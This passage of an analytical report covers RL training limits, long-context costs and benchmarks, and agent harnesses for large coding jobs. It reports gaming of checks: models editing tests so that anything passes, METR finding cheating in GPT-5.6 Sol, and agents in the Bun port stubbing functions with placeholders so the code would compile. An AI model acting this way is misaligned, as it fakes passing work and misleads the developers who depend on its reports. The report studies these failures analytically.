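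Tasks also become less useful for training as the model improves. GRPO needs groups of attempts that include both passes and failures. Once the model passes 95% of the time, only 34% of groups of eight contain both, and at 99% only 8% do. The developer then needs harder tasks that the model can still sometimes pass. One solution is to start the agent partway through a hard task and move the starting point earlier as it improves.

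### Tests that reward the wrong thing

More practice helps only if the grader rewards the right behaviour. Suppose the model solves a task honestly in 20% of its attempts, but 1% of the time it edits the test so that anything passes. The average score is

0.99 × 0.20 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.208

An attempt that edits the test has an advantage of +0.792, while an honest attempt has an average advantage of −0.008. Training therefore reinforces cheating, even though cheating was rare at the start and honest work produced nearly all passes. METR found cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol, as one would expect if the model had been trained with graders it could fool.

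Developers can lock the test files, add hidden tests and have another model review the work. These measures catch known tricks, but a stronger agent will find new ones. A method that learns more from each attempt would also learn a trick from fewer successes. On-policy distillation is harder to game, because a high rating means the teacher would probably have done the same. However, the student inherits the teacher's faults.

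Even an honest agent learns only what the grader measures. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, 2026) finds support for the view that RL works well when checking an answer is easier than producing one, because training then only has to search among solutions that are optimal for a fairly simple checker. In software, a simple checker can confirm that a bug is gone, but it can't easily measure whether the fix will make next year's features harder to build, which engineers learn by working with the code over time.

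### Learning on the job by checking one's own work

People at work rarely have a grader. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel (2025) called continual learning a huge bottleneck and doubted that models could get around it by building a practice environment for every skill they need.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, replied that RL could work much more like human learning. His best guess is that people learn on the job mostly by noticing that something went well or badly, sometimes because a colleague tells them, and then changing their behaviour after very few examples. He thinks the brain does something analogous to an RL update. On this view, models lag behind people in two ways:

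- They are worse at robust self-checking, which means judging their own work correctly even when training rewards them for fooling the judge.
- They have lower sample efficiency, partly because they are worse at working out what caused a success or failure.

Greenblatt regards both as differences of degree and expects them to shrink. He also expects developers to make up for low sample efficiency with more compute and more practice tasks, and by having one model learn something once and use it everywhere. He thinks AI may automate AI research before it learns as efficiently as the best people do.

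SDPO gives his argument some support, since it is a simple form of self-checking and worked better in larger models. But it also shows that self-checking can be fragile. When Hübotter and colleagues updated the version of the model that judged attempts as fast as the version that made them, accuracy peaked at 36% and training eventually broke down. When they kept the judge fixed or updated it slowly, accuracy peaked at about 50%. SDPO also had test results to learn from, whereas an engineer deciding between two designs has no such results.

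Greenblatt argued that sample efficiency was improving, but when asked for evidence, he acknowledged that there was little public proof of substantial recent gains in RL algorithms. He relied mainly on companies' strong incentive to find such gains. SDPO and GEPA have since provided better evidence, though only for small models and short tasks.

In a discussion of how companies might train their own agents, one commenter suggested that RL needs thousands of sequential updates to produce a really new ability. At one update a day, 1,000 updates would take 2.7 years. The reply was that a whole organization would supply much more data than one worker. More data would make each update more reliable, but the updates would still have to happen one after another.

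The figure of thousands is only an impression. The SDPO and distillation runs took about 80 and 150 steps respectively, but they strengthened skills the models already partly had. Learning a company's deployment rules is probably closer to strengthening a partial skill than to acquiring a new ability, so it may need far fewer updates. Learning to judge which designs will last could need many more.

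No sound study appears to have measured how many attempts people and current language models need to learn the same unfamiliar software job. A fair comparison would have to give both the same feedback as they learned a tool or programming language new to them, then test them on fresh problems. It would also have to report what the model learned in context separately from what it learned through its weights. Such a study seems feasible, since GEPA learned from as few as 79 attempts on one benchmark, and a person could make that many in a few weeks.

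## What long contexts cost and how reliably models use them

In-context learning avoids the many attempts that RL requires, but all the relevant text has to fit in the context window. Longer windows take a lot of memory and computation, and models have often overlooked much of what was in them. The best models of late 2026 can quite reliably find a given passage among nearly a million tokens. There is less evidence that they can combine information from many passages, as work on a large codebase often requires.

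### How attention works

Attention is the part of a language model that lets each token draw on earlier ones. Suppose an agent is writing a call to a function that was defined 200,000 tokens earlier. To choose the right arguments, it needs information from the definition. Each layer of the model gets it like this:

1. The model computes three lists of numbers for every token, called a query, a key and a value. Roughly, the query represents what information would help at this point, the key represents what kind of information the token offers, and the value is the information itself.
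2. It multiplies the current token's query by the key of each earlier token, which gives every earlier token a score.
3. It converts the scores into weights that add up to 1.
4. It adds up the values in proportion to their weights and passes the result on.

For a query q, keys kⱼ of length d and values vⱼ, this is

wⱼ = exp(q·kⱼ/√d) / Σᵢ exp(q·kᵢ/√d)

output = Σⱼ wⱼvⱼ

If training has gone well, the function's definition gets a high weight and unrelated code gets almost none. Each layer has dozens of "heads" that compute such weights in parallel, so one can track function names while another tracks indentation.

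A model compares every token with every earlier token, so doubling the length of the text quadruples the work, as Dotson (2026) explains in *Subquadratic releases Savant AI model to bring low-cost, ultra-long-context reasoning to agents*.

### Memory, arithmetic and Patel's billion tokens

A model that recomputed all keys and values for each new token would waste most of its effort, so the software stores them in a cache. With the cache, the work per new token grows in proportion to the length n instead of n², according to *Towards Long-Context Memory*, but the cache eventually exceeds the chips' memory. Meta's Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, each with 8 key-value heads of size 128. At 2 bytes per number, one token takes up

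2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes

or about 0.33 MB, where the first 2 counts keys and values separately. A million tokens take up about 330 GB, more than twice as much as the model's weights. Users can share one copy of the weights, but each long conversation needs its own cache.

The amount of arithmetic grows faster. This model needs about 140 billion operations per token for its weights, plus 2.6 million for each earlier token that it attends to. Attention therefore needs more operations than the rest of the model after about 53,000 tokens, and 19 times as many by the millionth token.

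In July 2025, Patel argued that growth from 2 million tokens to 1 billion was economically implausible without a new architecture, according to TBPN Digest's *why continual learning—not raw intelligence—is the real bottleneck to AGI* (2025). The same model gives a rough test of this. The table assumes H100 chips with 80 GB of memory that cost $2 an hour and run at 40% of their peak 8-bit speed:

| Context | Cache | Chips needed to hold the cache | Cost of reading the text once |
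|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million tokens | 0.33 TB | 5 | $1 |
| 2 million | 0.66 TB | 9 | $4 |
| 50 million (five million lines of code) | 16 TB | 205 | $2,300 |
| 1 billion | 330 TB | 4,100 | $910,000 |

Patel is right about full attention. A text 500 times as long takes about 250,000 times as much arithmetic, and keeping a billion tokens ready for one user would cost about $8,200 an hour in chips.

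But an agent may not need a billion tokens. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* estimates that a person who reads 30,000 tokens a day and thinks at the speed of speech goes through about 35 million tokens a year. For an agent that works mostly with text, 50 million tokens would therefore cover more than a year of reading and thinking. Screen recordings need far more. At two images a second, a million tokens cover about half an hour, and eight months would take 10 billion. Holding 50 million tokens costs about $410 an hour in this example, so a tenfold reduction would make it cheaper than an engineer at $100 an hour.

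API prices reflect some of the cost of long contexts. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, accepts up to 922,000 tokens of input, but TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* (2026) reports that the price of input doubles once a request exceeds 272,000. Cached tokens cost $0.40 per million in shorter requests and $0.80 in longer ones. For an agent that calls the model 300 times, rereading 200,000 cached tokens on each call would cost $24, and rereading 900,000 would cost $216. Anthropic charges one rate across the million-token window of Claude Fable 5.2, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). At its price of $0.20 per million cached tokens, the 900,000-token job would cost $54.

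### Cheaper forms of attention

Developers have many ways to reduce these costs. They can store less about each token, compare fewer tokens, or replace the growing cache with a memory of fixed size. For the model above at a million tokens, some typical choices would have these effects:

| Design | Earlier tokens compared with each new one | Memory | What it can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 1 million | 330 GB | Nothing |
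| Cache compressed to a quarter | 1 million | 82 GB | Fine detail |
| Sparse attention, 2,000 tokens chosen | 2,000, plus the search for them | 330 GB | Anything the search misses |
| Sliding window of 8,000 tokens | 8,000 | 2.6 GB | Direct access to older text |
| Recurrent state | None | about 0.17 GB | Facts that later text overwrites |

Llama 3 70B already shares keys and values between heads. It has 64 query heads but only 8 key-value heads, so its cache is an eighth of the size it would be without sharing. DeepSeek uses latent attention, which saves more memory by storing a compressed version of the keys and values. Developers can also store each number in one byte instead of two. These methods save memory, but the number of comparisons between tokens still grows with the square of the context length.

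Sparse attention reduces the number of comparisons between tokens. The model first uses a little compute to estimate which earlier tokens matter, then applies full attention only to those. This can fail when a line of code looks irrelevant until the agent understands the bug. If the estimate leaves out that line, the rest of the model can't use it.

Two companies released sparse models in December. Subquadratic's Savant has a window of 4 million tokens, although the company offered a 12-million-token model in May. Its chief executive told Dotson that he wanted customers to get used to the smaller window before expanding it. 0G Labs' 0GM-2.0 has 35 billion parameters and can draw on up to 120 million tokens, as Riley (2026) reports in *0G Labs unveils 0GM-2.0 AI model with 120 times the memory*. In theory, that is enough for the whole five-million-line codebase.

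0G Labs says its model beat GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 on seven of ten long-memory tests. The three rivals, which are larger, did better on TriviaQA, PopQA and NarrativeQA; the last two favour knowledge memorized in training. The largest gain over the original version of the method was on MuSiQue, where each question requires two to four separate facts and the score rose from 2.69 to 4.48 out of 5. Researchers had tested that original version only up to 4 billion parameters. The company ran the tests itself, and the rivals used a shared retrieval system that picked passages. The results therefore suggest that built-in memory can beat that retrieval system, but they don't show how the model would compare with a rival that had the whole text in its context window. Connecting four facts is also much easier than tracing a change through a codebase.

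Linear attention avoids the growing cache altogether. In its simplest form, each head keeps a square matrix S, the recurrent state. For each new token, the model updates the matrix and then reads from it:

S ← S + vkᵀ

output = Sq

When a model stores its context in a fixed-size memory, the computation per token stays the same however long the text is. But a 128 × 128 matrix can store at most 128 unrelated key-value pairs exactly, and any more will interfere with one another. Newer designs reduce this interference by learning what to keep and what to erase, but a fixed amount of memory can't hold every detail of an unlimited text. Many agents need exact details, such as the spelling of a variable or the third digit of a version number.

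Manifest AI's Power Retention combines recurrence with some of the advantages of attention. It could make training more than 10 times faster and inference more than 100 times faster, according to TWIML's *Recurrence and Attention for Long-Context Transformers with Jacob Buckman*. *10 Million Tokens of Input Context* reports that ATLAS, by Ali Behrouz and colleagues at Google, adds a trainable memory module and can process 10 million tokens. *Learning Long Context at Inference* describes TTT-E2E, a method by Arnuv Tandon, Karan Dalal and colleagues that keeps a fixed attention window and compresses older text into the model's weights as the model reads. The TTT-E2E model and Manifest AI's coding model each have only 3 billion parameters, so it is hard to say how well either approach would work in a frontier agent.

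A common compromise is to keep full attention in some layers and use a design that needs less compute and memory in the rest. With full attention in one layer out of four, the cache shrinks to about a quarter of its size, and the model can still look up exact details. Some of the compute still grows quadratically with context length, but that part is a quarter as large.

Patel's condition was a new architecture, and sparse and recurrent designs arguably meet it. They make contexts of tens of millions of tokens look affordable. A billion tokens still looks expensive for any design that stores something about every token, because even a cache a hundred times smaller would occupy about 40 chips for one user.

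### Advertised windows and effective context

Advertised context windows grew quickly for a few years and then stopped growing. According to *You Exist In The Long Context*, GPT-3 could take in about 2,000 tokens, and by 2024 Google offered a Gemini model that could take in 2 million. Epoch AI put the growth at 30x a year, which would have brought windows to 1.8 billion tokens by 2026. Instead, the models that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI released in November all have windows of about 1 million tokens. Cost is one reason. Google DeepMind had a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro with a 10-million-token window but decided not to release it because it was too expensive to run.

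Another reason may be that customers don't fill their context windows. Subquadratic's chief executive says the companies it works with typically limit themselves to 100,000 to 200,000 tokens, even with models that accept a million. He sells long contexts, so he has an interest in calling this a missed opportunity, but the habit is consistent with what other users report. In late January 2026, some users complained that Gemini 3 Pro lost track of information after 32,000 tokens, according to R&D World.

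Agents can also fail for reasons other than missing facts. In Vending-Bench, where a model runs a simulated vending machine business, some models suddenly lose large sums long before their context windows are full. Epoch AI notes that models can dwell on earlier mistakes in a long conversation, which makes users prefer to start a new one. The length of context a model can use effectively therefore depends on the task. For example, a model might find a quotation in a context of 900,000 tokens but manage a business sensibly for only 100,000.

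### How the tests work

The oldest kind of test hides one odd sentence in a long text, such as a server password in a collection of essays, and asks the model about it. Attention finds the sentence easily because nothing else in the text resembles the answer. With eight hidden facts instead of one, GPT-5.5's score at a million tokens falls from 96% to 74% and DeepSeek V4 Pro's from 78% to 41%, according to *Context window lie* (2026), a comparison by the software vendor CodingFleet.

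MRCR (multi-round coreference resolution) tests whether a model can find the right answer among near-duplicates. The model reads a long artificial conversation in which a user makes the same request several times, and must then reproduce one particular reply. LLM Stats' *OpenAI-MRCR* gives the example of returning the second poem about tapirs. The 8-needle version has eight such poems, so recognizing the topic isn't enough. The score measures how closely the model's text matches the right poem. Coding agents face a similar problem when a file has changed eight times during a session and only the latest version is correct.

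NoLiMa, a benchmark that Modarressi and colleagues introduced in February 2025, tests whether models can find a passage that shares no keywords with the question. If a document places a server in Reykjavik and the question is which server is in Iceland, the model has to connect the two names to find the sentence. GPT-4o, one of the better models at the time, scored 99.3% on short texts but 69.7% at 32,000 tokens, a quarter of its advertised window.

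GraphWalks tests reasoning over many facts. The model gets a long list of connections between points and has to find, for instance, every point exactly three steps from a given start. A single missed connection can make the answer wrong. The task resembles working out which parts of a program a change might affect, but without the ambiguity of real code.

Benchmarks that use real codebases are closer to an engineer's work. LongCodeBench (2025) gives a model a real bug and long stretches of the repository, then runs the project's tests on its fix. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success rate fell from 29% to 3% as the context grew. These results are harder to interpret than MRCR scores, because a model can find all the relevant code and still fail to fix the bug.

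### Scores from 2025 and 2026

In August 2025, retrieval at moderate lengths looked nearly solved, with GPT-5 scoring 95.2% on the 2-needle version of MRCR at 128,000 tokens, according to LLM Stats. Models differed widely on longer texts with more needles. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 brings one million token context window* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 18.5% on the 8-needle version at a million tokens. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) points out that GPT-5.2's scores had looked almost perfect partly because its context window ended at 256,000 tokens. The decline became visible when GPT-5.4 extended the window to a million.

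The table gives 8-needle scores, roughly in order of release. All Things How reports the comparison of Opus 4.6 with its successor, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the most recent results:

| Model | Shorter texts | Up to 1 million tokens | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | not given | 18.5% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.9% at 256,000 | 78.3% | All Things How |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% at 128,000 to 256,000 | 26.3% | CodingFleet |
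| GPT-5.4 | not given | 36.6% | *Long Context Benchmarks* |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.2% at 256,000 | 32.2% | All Things How |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5% at 256,000 to 512,000 | 73.8% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100.0% at 256,000 to 512,000 | 96.3% | OpenAI |

OpenAI's long-text scores cover lengths from 512,000 to a million tokens, whereas the Claude and Gemini scores are for a million, so small differences between companies mean little. OpenAI's own models still improved very fast, from 63 points short of a perfect score in March to 26 by early summer and under 4 in September. The programmer Simon Willison wrote that OpenAI may have "vanquished one of the ongoing challenges with long context processing" (Willison (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra*), though he hadn't yet used the model.

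GraphWalks scores have risen too. On texts above 128,000 tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 61.5% and Claude Mythos Preview scored 80.0%, according to LLM Stats' *Graphwalks BFS >128k*. Google reports that Gemini 4 Neon scored 95.2% on texts between 256,000 and a million tokens (NDTV Profit's *Google Rolls Out Gemini 4 Neon With One Million-Token Context Window*). The two sets of scores may cover different versions of the task, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large improvement.

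Developers report most of these scores for their own models, and OpenAI reports its best result across reasoning settings. MRCR and GraphWalks are artificial tasks that a program can generate and grade in unlimited numbers, so a developer could easily raise the scores by training on similar ones. A late-2026 score on a benchmark like NoLiMa or LongCodeBench at several lengths would be more informative about coding agents than another near-perfect MRCR result.

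### Why 99% may not be enough

Small error rates compound over many facts just as they do over many steps. Suppose a migration to a new database depends on 100 details scattered through a codebase, and the model recalls each with 99% reliability. If the errors are independent, the chance that it recalls all of them is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

| Reliability per fact | All of 20 facts | All of 100 facts |
|---|---|---|
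| 96.3% | 47% | 2% |
| 99% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% |

The 96.3% row uses Astra's MRCR score for illustration. Most facts in a codebase don't have seven near-duplicates, so Astra would probably do better on an ordinary job.

The chance of recalling every fact also depends heavily on whether errors are independent. If the 1% of errors all occurred in the same few jobs, perhaps because the model misunderstood the question, it would recall every fact in up to 99% of jobs with the same average reliability. Real errors are probably partly clustered. An agent can also reduce errors by checking its work. If running the tests or searching the code again catches nine misses out of ten, reliability per fact rises from 99% to 99.9%, and the chance of getting all 100 right rises to 90%. This may be why agents do useful work in large repositories despite imperfect recall. Checking helps less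 when a mistake causes no visible failure, as when the agent forgets a rule about how long to keep customer data.

### Architecture or too little practice

Full attention can in principle retrieve any token in the window, but retrieval gets harder as the text grows because the attention weights must add up to 1. Suppose the right token's score is 10 higher than that of every other token. Among 1,000 tokens, it gets 96% of the weight. Among a million, it gets only 2%, and the rest is spread over irrelevant text. To get back to 96%, the model would need a gap of about 17. Training can produce a larger gap, but training mostly on short texts does little to encourage one.

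Long contexts also make it harder for models to represent position. Many models rotate each token's query and key to represent its position, and distances longer than those in training produce combinations of rotations the model was not trained on. Developers address this by slowing the rotations. Latent Space describes how the company Gradient extended Llama 3's context window to a million tokens by adjusting the number that sets the rotation frequency. Extending the window this way is much easier than teaching a model to use a million tokens well, which helps explain why advertised context windows became so much longer than the contexts models could use effectively.

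Good material for training models to use long contexts is scarce, because few texts are a million tokens long and even fewer end with a question that depends on a detail near the beginning. For the Llama-sized model above, one text of a million tokens also takes about nine times as much computation as a hundred texts of 10,000 tokens each. Epoch AI nonetheless finds that RL has already made models significantly better at using their contexts.

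Claude Opus 4.7 scored far below Opus 4.6 on MRCR at both lengths, although it has the same advertised window and was better at coding, scoring 87.6% on SWE-bench Verified compared with 80.8% for Opus 4.6. Limited window capacity can't easily explain the drop. A change in what Anthropic trained the model to do seems more likely, and CodingFleet also describes the drop as a tradeoff rather than a loss of capability. But Anthropic hasn't published enough about the two architectures to rule out that Opus 4.7 uses a form of attention that needs less compute.

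OpenAI's rapid gains are also consistent with better training, but they could equally have come from an unpublished change in architecture. The clearest test would be to train one architecture on different amounts of long-context data and evaluate it on tasks unlike those in its training.

When models with full attention fail to find a passage, the cause is probably more their training than their architecture, and developers have made fast progress on this problem. Sparse and recurrent models also have an architectural limit, because training cannot recover a detail that the model has skipped or overwritten. Reasoning over a whole codebase is the hardest case to judge. A model may have to notice that two distant pieces of code conflict without being asked about either, and developers have far fewer automatically graded examples of that than of finding a passage.

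## Keeping a coding job going beyond one context window

When a job needs more text than the context window can hold, the harness controls what the model sees at each step. It can let the agent search for code on demand, compact the history, keep working files, or give parts of the job to other agents. These techniques already support very large jobs when the parts are fairly independent and tests reveal mistakes. They work much less well when each decision affects the ones that follow.

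### One long job, step by step

Suppose an agent has to move a company's billing system to a new payment provider. The company has 50 million tokens of code, the model has a context window of 1 million tokens, and each round of the agent's loop adds about 3,000 tokens to the context.

The agent first searches for the name of the old provider's library, finds 140 files, and reads the code around each match. But a nightly report may use the old provider's invoice numbers without mentioning the library. The search would miss that file, and the agent couldn't tell from the results that anything was missing.

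After about 330 rounds the window is full, so the harness compacts the history into a summary. A 5,000-token summary would be 200 times shorter than the original. It will probably include the goal, the finished files and the next step, but it may leave out an odd rounding rule for refunds that the agent saw in round 40 and won't need until round 400. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) points out that compaction presumes some early details are safe to forget. The losses also accumulate, because each summary builds on the last one. If a detail has a 90% chance of surviving each compaction, its chance of surviving ten is about 35%.

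Working files help with this because the agent can save the exact rounding rule in a file and reread it after each compaction. However, the agent has to recognize that the rule matters before the history disappears. Files can also go out of date, and an agent that relies on an old plan will repeat the plan's errors.

Finally, the agent can give the work on invoices to one sub-agent and the work on refunds to another. Each sub-agent is another instance of the model with its own window. It returns a short report, so the main agent reads a few hundred tokens instead of several hundred thousand. But neither sub-agent's window includes what the other has learned. They may each write a currency converter that rounds differently from the other's, while the main agent receives only two reports of success.

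### Models that call themselves

In an ordinary harness, the main agent has to write out each sub-agent's assignment, which is impractical for thousands of them. A recursive language model avoids this by writing a program that creates the assignments:

1. The harness stores the whole input as a variable in a Python session. The model sees only basic facts about it, such as its length and first few words.
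2. The model writes code that inspects the input and cuts it into pieces.
3. The code calls a model on each piece, in a loop if necessary, and stores the answers in new variables.
4. The model sees a short extract of any printed output and writes more code, until it has a final answer.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on four tasks, using GPT-5 as the main model and the smaller GPT-5-mini for most calls. One task requires finding information in a code repository, and another requires finding it in 1,000 documents. OOLONG requires classifying almost every line of a text, and OOLONG-Pairs requires comparing almost every pair of entries.

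| Method | Repository questions (up to 4.2 million tokens) | 1,000 documents (6 to 11 million) | OOLONG (131,000) | OOLONG-Pairs (32,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Compaction | 58.0 | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| Coding agent with the input in a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| Recursive model, one level of calls | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Recursive model, three levels | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

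An ordinary coding agent did just as well at finding information, as long as the harness put the input in a file. Recursion made a large difference only on OOLONG-Pairs. That input easily fits in GPT-5's window, so GPT-5 didn't fail for lack of space. A thousand entries make almost 500,000 pairs, which a program can work through but a single pass over the text can't.

Recursion doesn't always help. With Qwen3-Coder as the main model, the setup scored 56% on the repository questions with one level of recursive calls and 66% without them. The comparison with compaction is somewhat unfair, because the summaries came from the much weaker GPT-5-nano.

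Recursive calls can lose information, just as sub-agents can. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes each call as working in its own local context and returning only its answer. If a call finds a problem outside its question, that information won't reach the main model. The inputs in these tests also stayed fixed, whereas a codebase changes while the agent works on it.

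### One model with two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 shows unusually clearly how much context management can matter. The ARC Prize Foundation's benchmark consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's context management, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations.

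| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra did far better with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. On games it solved with both harnesses, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens. ARC Prize found Astra's notes exceptionally precise, with a compact shorthand for objects, rules and plans, but they evidently left out much that the model needed.

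Most of the difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra is probably due to the model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes large gains for Sol, the earlier model, to retained reasoning and compaction, but tripling Sol's 7.8% score with the Standard harness would give only about 23%. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of compaction from that of retained reasoning, because the adapter does both.

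With the adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. This is good evidence that a model can learn quickly within one short task. But the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize says they don't represent how open-ended the real world is. A way of summarizing that preserves a game's rules may still lose the reasons for design decisions made over a year of coding.

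### How code deteriorates when agents keep extending it

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests how an agent's early design decisions affect its later work. It has 36 problems, divided into 196 checkpoints. In one problem, the agent first writes a program that searches Python files. At later checkpoints, it must add two more languages, searches based on code structure, automatic fixes, and another three languages. An agent that builds Python's rules into every function will have to rewrite much of the program.

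At each checkpoint the agent starts with an empty context and gets only the new specification and the existing code. The specification describes what the program should do but not how to organize it, and the tests are hidden. GPT-5.5, the best of 15 models, passed the core tests at 66.8% of checkpoints and all the new tests at 28.1%. It passed all the new tests and every test from earlier checkpoints at only 14.8%. No model completed a whole problem.

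The benchmark also measures erosion, the share of a program's complexity in functions with more than ten independent paths through them. The complexity of a function is

number of paths × √(lines of code)

For example, a 100-line function with 16 paths counts as 160, and four 25-line functions, each with 4 paths, together count as 80. A program made of these five functions has an erosion of 160/240, or 67%. The agents' programs averaged 68%, compared with 34% for 473 human-written Python repositories. Erosion rose during 77% of agent runs and in 53% of the human repositories. In one problem, the main function in Claude Opus 4.7's program grew from 38 lines to 240.

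Orlanski and colleagues report that erosion grew five times as fast per checkpoint as per human commit. This comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because a checkpoint adds a whole feature and many commits are small. Telling agents to avoid wordy and overbuilt code made their programs cleaner from the start. But the instructions generally didn't stop the code from getting worse later, and fewer checkpoints passed every test.

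Newer models have improved surprisingly little. On Snorkel AI's live leaderboard, *SlopCode Bench*, GPT-6 Astra passes every test at 32 of 196 checkpoints (16.3%), compared with 29 for GPT-5.5. The measure is strict, since one early mistake can cause failures at every later checkpoint. The standard prompt also didn't ask agents to leave design notes for later agents, which might have helped. Still, these programs presumably fit in one window, so a larger window alone wouldn't fix the problem.

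### The Bun port

A much larger project, the translation of Bun from the programming language Zig to Rust, went far better. Bun is a program for running and building JavaScript software, and Anthropic bought it in December 2025. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents translated its 535,496 lines between 3 and 14 May. At ten tokens a line, the original code is more than five times the size of a million-token window.

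Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, supervised the work alone. He ran about 50 workflows, with up to 64 instances of a pre-release Claude Fable 5 working at once:

1. He spent three hours discussing with Claude how to translate common Zig patterns, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. Agents also listed how long each piece of data has to stay in memory, which Rust needs to know.
2. After a trial on three files, agents translated all 1,448. One agent wrote each file, two others looked for mistakes, and a fourth made corrections. The reviewers had separate context windows and didn't see the author's reasoning.
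3. Agents divided up roughly 16,000 compiler errors.
4. They then worked through the failing tests until the whole suite passed on six platforms.

According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the translation itself took about two days. Most of the time therefore went into making the result work. The port would have cost about $165,000 at API prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year.

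Several features made the port easy to divide. The average file had 370 lines, or about 3,700 tokens, so an agent could fit the original, the guide and the translation in a small part of one context window. Agents could take most design decisions from the old code. The compiler caught many inconsistencies between files, and the test suite caught many of the rest. The suite makes over a million checks on each of the main platforms, and it is written in TypeScript, so it didn't need translating.

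The parts of the work that weren't independent caused trouble. The new code had circular dependencies between modules, and agents had to plan and carry out a separate reorganization to remove them. Early on, agents sharing a repository disrupted one another's work with Git commands. Some also made code compile by replacing functions with empty placeholders. Sumner noticed such problems and changed the instructions, so the project depended partly on his knowledge of Bun.

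The port introduced 19 known regressions, which the team has since fixed. In one, a line inside a debugging check also updated a list of files. Zig runs that line in every build, but Rust removes it from release builds. The two versions looked equivalent, and the tests didn't reveal the difference.

Sumner works for Anthropic and has an interest in the result, but others can verify part of it. Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files inside the released Claude Code program, so the new version is in wide use. The result is strong evidence that agents can complete a job far larger than their window when an old program and its tests specify what to build, though SlopCodeBench provides neither.

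### Agents and people over several days

The Japanese website AtCoder runs heuristic contests, which set optimization problems with no known best answer. Contestants can keep improving their solutions for up to two weeks. *When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) compared agents and past contestants with a simple baseline of making many independent attempts and keeping the best.

This baseline improves very slowly. Suppose the scores follow a normal distribution, measured in standard deviations above the mean. For large x, the chance that an attempt scores above x is roughly e^(−x²/2), leaving out a less important factor. Among k attempts, the expected number above x is therefore about

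k · e^(−x²/2)

This falls to 1 when x²/2 = ln k, so the best attempt is at about

x = √(2 ln k)

Now compare a worker whose typical attempt improves by just 0.01 standard deviations each time:

| Attempts | √(2 ln k) | Actual average for the best of k | Typical attempt by the learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.7 | 3.2 | 10.0 |

The learner is far behind after 100 attempts but pulls ahead after about 300. No learner improves at a constant rate forever, but one who gained only a fixed amount with each doubling of effort would also pull ahead eventually.

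Liu and colleagues measured progress in Elo points, where a lead of 400 means odds of 10 to 1. If one person makes n attempts and another makes m, each attempt is equally likely to be the best of them all. The odds are therefore n to m, and the difference is

400 · log₁₀(n/m)

Independent attempts gain exactly 400 points for every tenfold increase in compute, whatever the distribution of scores.

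Four agents, including Codex with GPT-5.5 and Claude Code with Opus 4.8, could use up to 100 million tokens on each of 14 problems. Several initially gained more than 400 points per tenfold increase in tokens, but at the largest budgets all four had fallen below that rate, and starting again would have been a better use of tokens than continuing. On one packing problem, three sessions that shared 100 million tokens beat a single long session by 264 points, which corresponds to odds of about 4.6 to 1.

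By contrast, in seven long AtCoder contests, each doubling of time brought the leading human contestants a larger gain than the last. Liu and colleagues also ran GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 4.8 for several days on one contest. Both models improved quickly and then leveled off, and the ten best contestants eventually overtook them.

That is the only contest in which people and agents share a time axis. The contestants were also leading finishers, and selecting them by final result favours those who improved late. Even so, the curves for people and agents differ greatly in shape, and continued learning is a plausible explanation.

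The cause of the agents' slowdown is less certain. They lost their advantage over independent attempts after the first few compactions, which suggests that lost context may have slowed them. Liu and colleagues also suggest that agents commit to one approach early and then only refine it. By the formula above, going from 1,000 to 100,000 attempts at the same approach adds only about 1.1 standard deviations, so a better approach could easily add more. Testing the same agents with windows of different sizes would help distinguish these explanations.

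### Whether every project divides into window-sized parts

In a 2026 forum discussion, a software engineer asked for an example of a software project that even a much smarter model couldn't do in pieces of a million tokens. The engineer expected to make good progress even after losing all long-term memory every night, given a million words of notes. Someone objected that the notes would be whatever the engineer had written most recently, not a careful selection. The engineer replied that agents do select what to keep, through compaction and sub-agents. Others pointed to unwritten knowledge and the difficulty of coordination, which are general obstacles rather than an example of such a project.

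Size alone is a weak reason to think a project can't be divided. A codebase of 50 million tokens can be split into 100 parts of 500,000 tokens, and any two parts fit in one window. Checking all 4,950 pairs for conflicts would take about 5 billion tokens of reading. The Bun port used 5.9 billion tokens of uncached input, so the check would be expensive but possible. But it would miss many problems that involve three or more parts, and the model would still have to recognize the conflicts it saw.

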